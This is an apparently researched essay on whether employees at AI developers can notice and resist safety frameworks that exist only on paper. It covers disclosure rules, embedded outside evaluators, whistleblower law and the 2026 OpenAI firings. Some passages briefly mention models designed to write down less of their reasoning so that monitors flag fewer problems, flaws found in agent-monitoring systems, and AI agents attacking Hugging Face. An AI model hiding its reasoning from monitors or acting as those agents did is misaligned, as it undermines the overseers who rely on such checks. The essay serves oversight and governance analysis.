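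Companies bought back less stock if they had more powerful chief executives, or if their directors had links to firms that had not carried out their own buyback plans. Power alone had a small effect, about 0.4 percentage points a year for a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average. The links, through which a company could learn that a plan need not be carried out, had a larger effect, especially where the chief executive was powerful. Suppose one company's directors have links only to firms that bought back nothing, and another's only to firms that completed their plans. In one version of the model, the first company bought back about 2.2 percentage points less per year, other things equal. The difference grew to about 3.6 points with a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average.

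Companies also applied the lesson from one policy to another. Westphal and Zajac had earlier found that 54 percent of long-term incentive plans for executives, which were supposed to tie pay to performance, never led to any grant of shares. Companies that had left such a plan unused later carried out less of their planned buybacks. The pattern was weaker among companies that had neglected an earlier buyback, perhaps because neglecting the same policy twice is easier to spot.

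A company may fail to carry out a buyback for innocent reasons, such as a price war or an unexpected research project. Westphal and Zajac accept this but argue that such events are unlikely to correlate with the chief executive's power over the board. They also controlled for cash flow, debt, size and industry. The argument seems reasonable, although boards that share directors may resemble each other in ways the controls missed.

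Investors could eventually look up how many shares a company had bought. Yet Westphal and Zajac report that, in a separate study, they found no sign that the stock market discounted new buyback plans as evidence of unfulfilled ones accumulated. Companies in which large institutions held more of the stock carried out less of their plans. People with the information and expertise to detect an empty policy can still reward it.

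For AI developers, this means that one company's broken promise can affect safety researchers and executives at its rivals in opposite ways. If a developer ships a model without the tests it had promised and suffers no penalty, the researchers may become more suspicious of their own employers, while the executives learn that a developer can skip the tests without being punished. The executives don't need shared directors to find out, because senior people in the industry know each other and change companies. The researchers' suspicion has to outweigh what the executives have learned if it is to stop rivals from doing the same.

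Staff below the executives can also learn to keep policy and practice apart, since expertise in a policy includes knowing how little an organisation can do and still appear to comply. Westphal and Zajac mention an earlier case study of a small liberal arts college, where the affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over whom the college hired and promoted. The officer held much the same post as Tilcsik's reformists and used it to protect the gap between policy and practice.

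### Who has both the motive and the power

Across these cases, employees' knowledge of the gap predicts little by itself. The reformists, the knowledge managers, the teachers and the directors all knew or could easily find out. The reformists closed the gap because they wanted the policy for its own sake and could win control of decisions that the agency had to make anyway. Alex and Tom wanted their policy just as much, but the company didn't need their cooperation to run its plants. Insiders who want the policy but lack power over the work tend to adapt or leave, while those who gain from the gap defend it and, if powerful enough, widen it.

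At an AI developer, the people who want the safety framework followed may not have the power to enforce it. The staff who run the dangerous-capability tests mostly want it followed, but a launch can often proceed without them unless the rules give them a veto. The engineers who train the models could stop a launch by refusing to work, but many of them would find an enforced framework as irritating as the teachers found accountability. The employees most likely to reproduce what happened at Tilcsik's agency are therefore safety-minded people who work on the product itself or are senior enough to decide when it ships. Forty such people in the training teams would probably put a developer under more pressure to follow its framework than a hundred in a safety department whose reports nobody has to read.

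## What can employees at AI developers see?

To judge whether a developer follows its safety framework, an employee needs to know what the framework requires, know what the company did, and understand the subject well enough to compare the two. The framework is public, but most test results and details of safeguards stay inside the company, and few employees can interpret all of them.

Suppose a framework requires stricter safeguards once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A salesperson can understand that requirement, but may never learn that the model answered 62 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, and wouldn't know whether that score was alarming. If 200 employees care about safety, 120 of them can see the results, and 30 of those 120 can interpret them, then at most 30 can detect a gap between policy and practice unaided. They can explain it to the other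 170 if the company lets them discuss it.

### What developers promise their staff

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. This internal group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI can leave highly sensitive information out of the summary. Employees who suspect a violation can report it under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI's latest rewrite of the framework may change these provisions.

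A right to request a summary mainly helps employees who already suspect something. The summary might state that a model stayed below the High level in biology without mentioning that the testers had only three days to test it. An employee has to ask a tester to learn that.

Anthropic's staff receive information about risks without having to ask for it. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead, and share the unredacted version with "regular-clearance" staff. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, suggests that the unredacted report of February 2026 had at least five passages that the public version left out. Staff can also flag possible violations through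 an anonymous channel, and a third party checks once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. But the term "regular-clearance" suggests that some information requires a higher clearance, and a report that appears every few months can come too late to affect a launch.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has internal councils approve safety plans and has no obvious equivalent of the other two companies' provisions for ordinary staff.

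Few developers promise much in writing about how they will govern risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with quotations and reasoning to support each score. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median score for governance, which includes risk culture and transparency, was 20 percent. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have reached 75 percent, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

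Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Internal auditors check whether a company's practice matches its policy, and where there are none, employees have to do this on top of their own jobs. However, the study measured written commitments, so a company would get no credit if its employees freely discussed test results informally, and would score well for an excellent clause that employees were afraid to use. The scores also predate the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

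### What they may not find out

A model's internal design can affect whether its safeguards work, and developers keep these designs secret. Reasoning models write out their working in a "chain of thought", which OpenAI's researchers used to investigate how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, some staff at AI companies discussed efforts in 2026 to build models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. An engineer who doesn't know that a new model works this way might notice only that the monitoring system flags fewer problems, and take this as a sign that the model is safer.

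Some of OpenAI's staff evidently could discuss the subject. One researcher posted a proposal against such designs in a Slack channel with two dozen employees, including the chief scientist. But they are a small part of the company, and an employee outside such a channel might not know there was an issue to discuss.

Even staff who see the testing firsthand may be unable to show that it broke a rule. In 2024, three anonymous OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe, according to Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff. Both accounts could be honest. Whether a team breaks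 the policy by squeezing two weeks of tests into one depends on whether the policy sets a minimum and whether the team dropped any tests or merely worked late.

Vague wording makes these disputes harder to settle. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. An employee would struggle to prove that a company failed to consider something. The wording may also matter in court. California's AI law allows fines of up to $1m when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

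Terms that look precise can leave room for argument too. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their rate before October 2025 and attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values below and above the doubling in Anthropic's policy, and the policy measures against an earlier period. Two Anthropic researchers with the same figures could disagree in good faith about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

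### The security requirement that Anthropic changed in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for its new model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 was the third of its AI Safety Levels, a set of increasingly strict standards. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had relaxed the standard's security requirement so that it no longer required protection against theft of the model's weights by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights".

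Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that stolen weights contributed little to the risk of amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, and that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's job didn't depend on theft.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, publicly criticised the change the day after the announcement. He couldn't tell how many employees the exception covered, but thought it might be a large fraction of the technical staff. He also suspected that Anthropic's security met the new requirement but had not met the old one, so the company might have been breaching its own policy until it changed the wording. He accepted that there could be innocent explanations, for instance that Anthropic had met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up.

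Greenblatt could find the new wording because Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy. He couldn't find out when Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3, or how well it was protecting the weights that day. If the company reached that conclusion two days before it changed the requirement, it would have needed either full protection under the old wording or temporary restrictions for those two days. Some of its security staff presumably knew whether it had either. They may have objected internally, which outsiders would not have seen.

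The change may also have made it harder for other employees to judge the company's security. Greenblatt pointed out that one of the easiest ways for security-minded staff to judge it is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves. An engineer with access who saw an easy way to do so would have found a likely violation of the old policy, but the new wording permits that weakness.

Anthropic may have been right to relax the requirement. A company that writes rules for models it hasn't built yet will get some of them wrong, and it learns more as the rules take effect. But staff had only eight days to object before the announcement. After that, the company could correctly tell anyone who objected that it now met its standard.

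### Outside assessors with a desk in the building

Since 2025, outsiders have been able to see more of what employees see. That year, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees so that METR could review Anthropic's risk report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

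In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

OpenAI had run a smaller pilot that summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documentation but used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and that someone accompanied them on site. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary.

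In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the summer pilot and of METR's work at Anthropic.

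| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | October 2026, for a pilot in July and August | November 2026, for four months |
| Assessors | Six | Two | Six |
| Contact with staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI selects |
| What the company can withhold or redact | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model design | Sensitive information, from the published summary | Information it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons; confidential details in reports |
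| Publication | No prior approval; METR can comment on redactions | Assessors could not disclose the redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Reported by | CNA, UA.News | The Straits Times | thezvi, Mother Jones |

Assessors can do some things that employees can't, or won't. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without asking permission, and because publishing is its job, its staff have no reason to wait for somebody else to speak first. Its reports also inform employees, and an engineer on Anthropic's product team may learn more about the company's research from them than from colleagues. Assessors also bring skills that the company may lack. METR reports that outside researchers found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor AI agents during separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

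Still, assessors depend on employees for much of what they learn. METR's November report drew on interviews and informal Slack polls, in which staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR knew the unreleased models only by codenames that Anthropic had supplied for the purpose, so some employees knew more than it did. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that OpenAI's assessors have no access to the company's Slack and said that staff "help you find your blind spots".

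Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the November agreements fall well short. Thezvi argues that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Both could do this work well without checking whether OpenAI released a model before finishing the tests its framework required. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

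Two proposals would make it harder for a company to control the result of an evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the nature of their access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for escalating problems.

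Even on those terms, assessors would supplement employees' scrutiny rather than replace it. They have little of employees' bargaining power, because a model will train just as fast if METR's six people walk out. The company would lose some credibility, but it wouldn't need to find anyone to finish their code. An assessment could even weaken employees' position if managers answered an internal complaint by saying that independent experts had already looked into the matter, when those experts had examined only one training run.

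Assessors' usefulness to employees depends partly on whether the two can talk freely. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report a skipped test would therefore probably have to let the company know about the conversation first. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to third parties.

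## What does it cost an employee to leave or to speak?

### Equity in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Like many technology companies, OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. People who quit normally forfeit only the part that has not vested. OpenAI also claimed the power to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and it forbade leavers to mention that the agreement existed.

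Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused. He had quit OpenAI in April 2024 after "losing confidence" that it would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he stood to lose at nearly $2m, which he has described as most of his family's wealth.

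The news site Vox revealed the terms that May. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo could now keep his equity and speak freely.

The agreements were well designed to prevent disclosure. Departing employees stood to lose money if they talked, and this cost the company almost nothing because the money already belonged to them. Since those who signed were also barred from mentioning the agreement, the employees who stayed could not tell whether former colleagues were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

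Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though milder ones. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in an online forum in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing the terms since June, and that it would not enforce the old ones against anybody who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic began removing them just after the scandal at OpenAI, so the publicity probably helped employees at both companies.

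In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. Seven gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

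The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. A company should not forbid criticism about risks or punish critics by withholding vested equity. It should give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It should let them raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

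Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee. In a published account of its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI accepts that employees may report to government agencies, including California's Attorney General. But it says it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which leaves little room for the fourth commitment. Employees may need that commitment most, because evidence that a company skipped a safety test is nearly always confidential.

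### Breaking a promise without breaking a law

Whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report illegal conduct, but a developer that ignores its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the signatories of the 2024 letter could not rely on these laws because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

Securities law gave OpenAI's staff some help. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that OpenAI had illegally barred employees from disclosing safety risks. Senator Chuck Grassley cited their letter when he wrote to the company about its agreements. But the complaint was about the restriction on speaking, and securities law would not have helped someone who wanted to report an untested model. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that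 September that insiders needed a clear point of contact and legal protection.

California's AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under it, a large developer that skips a test its own framework requires can be violating state law as well as company policy. The law also prohibits retaliation against covered employees who report such a violation, or who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, from a single incident. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

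The table compares SB 53 with a federal bill and the position in the European Union. The details of the federal bill come from *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026), *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) and the unofficial summary in *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (congress.wiki).

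| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Pending in the Senate | In force; the AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from August 2026 |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff |
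| Which disclosures | Violations of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Security vulnerabilities; violations of federal law on AI; failure to respond to substantial dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate | The federal government, including Congress | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
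| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement and double back pay | Set by each member state |

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many of the people who might notice an empty policy. They clearly cover an evaluator who tests models for biological risk, but probably not an engineer who keeps the training clusters running, even one who joined because of the developer's safety promises. California's general whistleblower law may fill part of this gap, since it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute to the government, and a developer that ignores its safety framework now violates SB 53.

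An employee's protection depends just as much on whom she tells. Suppose the evaluator learns that managers launched a model with half of its biology tests unfinished. SB 53 protects her if she tells the Attorney General or her manager, but not if she tells a journalist, or a METR researcher who would understand the problem immediately. She may reasonably doubt that the Attorney General's office will know what to do with virology scores.

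If a company fires an employee after she makes a protected report, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This is strong legal protection, but the case could take years, during which she would have neither her job nor her unvested shares.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and report to senior officers and directors every quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, though in a team of four, colleagues could probably guess who had written it.

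The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors and protect people who report that a company failed to respond to a serious danger, even if the company broke no law. Employers could not make staff waive these rights by contract. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

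European law gives the broadest protection for public disclosure. A worker may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. However, a researcher in San Francisco would struggle to enforce a European directive against an American employer. The directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's London staff either, because Britain has left the EU. But British law already protects reports that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

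### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also taken part in the investigation. Wang co-led the programme that prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three had argued inside the company against model designs that would make a system's reasoning harder for people to monitor.

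The events that led to the firings began on 1 September, when The Information published an article about a technique that OpenAI had reportedly used in its model Astra. Within weeks, OpenAI told employees that it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, according to Hindustan Times, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

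OpenAI said that the three fired employees had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told National Public Radio that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). A spokeswoman said that using Signal for this work was not approved, but was not the only reason for the firings.

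The researchers say nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak says managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Some of those conversations were with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the logs. Balesni says managers told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal on monitoring, but says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and he had removed company secrets first.

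Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company did not object to the access itself, but OpenAI has not said whether it objected to something Wang did with the access or to another matter.

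A week after the firings, on 8 October, the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information's article and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a board-level memo, and said nobody had put this accusation to them. They urged the company to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They argued that if behaviour that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

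OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that they had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the text in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not describe the breach. They stood by the decision, denied that it had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also supported the letter's main recommendations and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

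On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they wanted to know what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

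The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI still included METR among the assessors it announced in November, though with less access than the researchers had asked for.

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. It was unclear at first what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

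In both cases OpenAI investigated a leak and fired people who had shown their work to outside experts and who said they had left out anything sensitive. But in the earlier case, Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what it fired him for. Other people could then judge whether sending that document deserved dismissal, and many thought it didn't. Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the later case. A company that learned that explaining a dismissal can hurt its reputation would say as little as possible the next time, even if it had good reasons for the dismissals.

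### Why outsiders can't tell the motive

A company has legitimate reasons to protect its secrets. A rival could save months of work by learning how a new model reasons, and a foreign government might want the same information. OpenAI may also have withheld the details to avoid a lawsuit, protect the former employees' privacy, or avoid confirming the leaked secret.

A company that enforced its rules fairly would still punish safety advocates more often than other staff if they broke the rules more often. Suppose half of the employees who work with outside safety groups use an unapproved messaging app for work, but only a tenth of other employees do. If the company fired everyone who used the app, it would fire people who work with safety groups at five times the rate of other staff, which would look like a purge to an outsider.

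Proof that the researchers broke a rule wouldn't settle the question either. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic would look for a broken rule, and it would have had a good chance of finding one here. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. He could have broken a rule written in September by doing what was accepted practice in August.

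The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If a colleague with no record of criticism had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their job, the firings would look like punishment. If the company had dismissed several uncontroversial engineers for similar conduct, its account would be more convincing. OpenAI's security staff questioned more people than these three, but outsiders don't know how many or what the company found.

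The three had criticised OpenAI openly for some time, which counts in its favour. Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer's petition to slow AI development, and if OpenAI had fired many of them, people would almost certainly have noticed.

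OpenAI therefore seems to tolerate opinions much more readily than contact with outsiders that might reveal information. But opinions alone can't show that a safety framework exists in name only. An employee can safely post that the company is moving too fast. To show that it launched a model without the required tests, the employee would need the dates, the test report and perhaps a message from a manager, all of which a confidentiality policy covers.

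An earlier dismissal was just as hard to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive a few weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and that her former coworkers know this.

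Colleagues deciding whether to speak may care less about the company's motive than about the risk of dismissal. If a researcher has $2m of unvested equity and thinks each frank conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 2 percent chance of dismissal, the expected loss is $40,000 per conversation, whether the danger comes from a vindictive executive or a strict security team. The researcher could avoid much of the risk from a strict security team by following its rules, but only if the rules are clear. When they aren't, a cautious person also avoids conversations that the company would have allowed.

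OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the three. It could publish its rules on contact with outside groups and let an independent lawyer review the investigation. Zvi notes that a company would make statements of support for open debate whether or not it meant them, so they don't help much.

### What a resignation costs

Most employees who object to a company's conduct will never face a leak investigation, and for them the main cost of leaving is unvested equity. Suppose a researcher joins with $4m of shares that vest evenly over four years, and resigns after eighteen months. She keeps $1.5m and gives up $2.5m. If the share price has tripled since she joined, she gives up $7.5m. The cost of leaving in protest therefore rises with the company's success, which may come from cutting corners on safety.

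Vesting also encourages people to delay. Her shares vest every three months, so she can always earn another $250,000, at the original price, by waiting until the next date. Each delay seems reasonable, and after a year she may have got used to whatever upset her.

Immigration rules can matter more than money. A foreign researcher on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. If the old employer was also sponsoring an application for permanent residence, a new employer may have to repeat part of the process. Being fired for speaking up is more dangerous for this researcher than resigning, because they could line up another job before resigning, but a dismissal would start the 60 days without warning.

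The damage to a career depends on how a person leaves. A good researcher who resigns politely can work almost anywhere in the industry. But if a former employer has publicly accused the researcher of mishandling secrets, rival companies may hesitate to make an offer, even if they privately believe the researcher's version, because they have secrets to protect too.

Other employers make leaving much easier. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. A rival that badly wants to hire someone can replace much of the equity they forfeit with a grant of its own. But people who leave over safety have fewer suitable offers than their skills suggest, because they may not want to work for a company they think is no safer.

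The three researchers' careers show how easily specialists can move between employers in this field. Before OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research. Government institutes and nonprofits generally pay much less than the companies, but they may care less about an accusation from OpenAI. METR hired Greenblatt after his part in the Hugging Face investigation and says it takes confidentiality seriously. But these organisations are small and could not hire several hundred people who resigned at once.

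Savings also make it easier to leave or speak up, especially for early employees who have been able to sell some of their shares. Someone with $5m in the bank and a citizen's right to stay in the country can resign without another job lined up. A colleague who joined six months ago on a visa, with nearly all of their equity still unvested, may agree completely with that person about the safety framework but say nothing.

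## Can safety-minded employees help an empty policy survive?

An employee who sees that a policy is empty and says nothing leaves it in place. Employees can also support such a policy more actively, often with good intentions, by reassuring outsiders about it, staying because they believe a rival would be worse, or doing careful work that makes the whole company look careful. They can also use their bargaining power to oppose caution.

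### Vouching for the commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and some critics blamed its employees as well as its executives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", according to thezvi. He had been asking them about an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities, which he thought Anthropic had made and broken. Many of the employees disputed this, but told him that the safety framework was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Ruben Bloom, another critic, likewise said that employees cited Anthropic's restraint in 2022 as a reason to worry less, then cited the framework after the company abandoned that restraint.

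Employees had some grounds for saying this, since the policy's original text committed Anthropic to pausing training or delaying release. One critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the second version allowed it to lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little risk. Anthropic would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. So an employee who told a friend in 2024 that the company would pause was describing part of the policy accurately but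 leaving out the conditions.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, replied that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. The proposal he developed with METR in 2023 sometimes let a cautious company continue if others were racing ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. He accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression of a unilateral promise, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself was consistent.

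Other employees offered narrower defenses. Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy showed clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But Thomas conceded that many employees had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they proved, and said he was among those who had acted poorly. He also thought the policy had helped recruit people who worried about safety, though less than the talk of not pushing the frontier had. His admission about how employees described the commitments is probably the best evidence that the critics are broadly right, because he supports the revision and nobody can check what employees said in private three years ago.

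People trust an employee's assurance about a safety policy because they assume that she knows what happens inside the company and would leave if the policy were empty. That reasoning works for a policy already in use, because she can compare it with what the company does. She can't yet do that with a promise to pause in the future. She may know everything about this month's tests without knowing what the executives will do when pausing becomes expensive, so even a sincere and well-informed assurance can be wrong.

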